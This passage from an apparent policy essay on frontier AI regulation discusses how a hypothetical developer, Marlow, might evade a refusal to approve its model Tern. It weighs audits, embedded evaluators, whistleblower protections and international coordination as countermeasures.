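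They also point out that a law that applies to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities, which is a serious problem for any rule based on test results. Lawmakers could use spending to decide which companies must test, then use the results to decide which models need approval.

The approach also has gaps. A company might divide its spending among several firms, although this would be hard to hide with so few frontier developers, and courts already have ways to treat firms under common control as one. Smaller companies are a more serious problem. Once a cheap model can do what Tern does, its developer may spend far less than $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

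A duty to report dangers is also different from a duty to get permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and their examples range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. If lawmakers add a power to refuse, someone still has to decide which systems a refusal covers. Developer-level regulation would better inform that decision, but it wouldn't replace the record or the binding refusal.

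### Who would notice a false classification?

These rules work only if someone discovers the evasion. The FTC discovered the Edwards arrangement while investigating a separate deal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. An AI regulator shouldn't rely on such luck, and three groups might notice a false classification from the inside.

The first option is independent auditing. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. An annual audit can come many months after a release, when the model may already have a successor, so it is better at deterring false classifications than at stopping them.

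Auditors would be more useful if they checked a sample of the decisions that no review was needed. Suppose a company makes 200 such decisions a year and four are wrong. A random sample of 40 has a 59% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 100 a 94% chance. An auditor who concentrated on the most capable models would probably do better. But the company would first have to record every such decision, which is another reason to require an entry for exemptions.

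Assessors who work inside a company can see much more, and sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from the evaluation group METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

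Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, which could matter more than the redactions, because an assessor studying one model's behaviour might never see the message explaining why another model needs no review. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results could presumably decline to renew them. A law could give embedded assessors access to every classification decision and let them send an unredacted report to the regulator. But staff might become more guarded around the assessors, or assessors who depend on the company for access might become too friendly with it.

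Employees are often the only people who know why a classification changed. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a marketing employee whose boss tells them to start calling a general model a "coding tool" might not qualify. The law should protect anyone who works on a model, including contractors, if they reasonably believe that its classification is false. Some reports would be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so a report should trigger a check of the file, not an automatic halt.

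### What Marlow could still do

With all these rules in place, Marlow's options after the refusal would look quite different:

| Marlow's move | What stops it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release Tern as the next Wren | The record and the binding refusal | Marlow hides the link between the models |
| Move Wren towards Tern in small steps | Strict default, with comparison to the last fully reviewed version | Tests miss the new ability |
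| Sell Tern as a bug-finding tool | The refusal binds every channel | A weak access limit passes as new evidence |
| Give Tern to "research partners" or publish the weights | The refusal covers exempt forms of release | Theft or a leak |
| Split Tern into two models | Anti-avoidance rule and call-in power | Customers combine models from unrelated companies |
| Distil Tern into smaller models | The record follows derivatives, and the authority can call them in | Marlow lies about its training data |
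| Apply to another testing firm or panel | The record and the binding refusal | Appeal experts repeat the first reviewer's mistake |
| Keep Tern for its own staff | Developer-level reporting | Reporting alone doesn't stop the use |
| Seek approval abroad | The refusal still blocks sales at home | Marlow publishes the weights from abroad |

The legitimate routes stay open, so Marlow could still retrain Tern or restrict who can use it. The original reviewer would decide whether either change was material, and Marlow could appeal. If all goes smoothly, the extra step adds about two weeks.

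Internal use is harder to regulate. Marlow's engineers could keep using Tern to build its successor while the regulator read reports about Tern. A binding refusal could extend to internal use, but the regulator would then need to distinguish ordinary use of Tern from research to make it safer. The best solution may be a separate sign-off for internal use, with conditions on security and on how much Tern can do without supervision. Marlow would be tempted to describe ordinary work as safety research, but embedded assessors would be well placed to notice.

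Marlow might also threaten to leave the country. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help much if the country's rules apply to anyone who sells there, as the EU's AI Act does. Marlow would either need the same approval as before or lose a large market. But the country's regulator could no longer easily inspect Marlow's offices or question its staff. And if Marlow published Tern's weights from abroad, people in the country it left could download them within minutes.

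Governments could reduce this risk by sharing refusal records and accepting foreign approvals only from authorities that do the same. This would work among countries that want similar protection, but a country that hoped to attract developers with an easy review would have little reason to join. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that national controls on possessing powerful models, even strict ones, would work without intensive international coordination.
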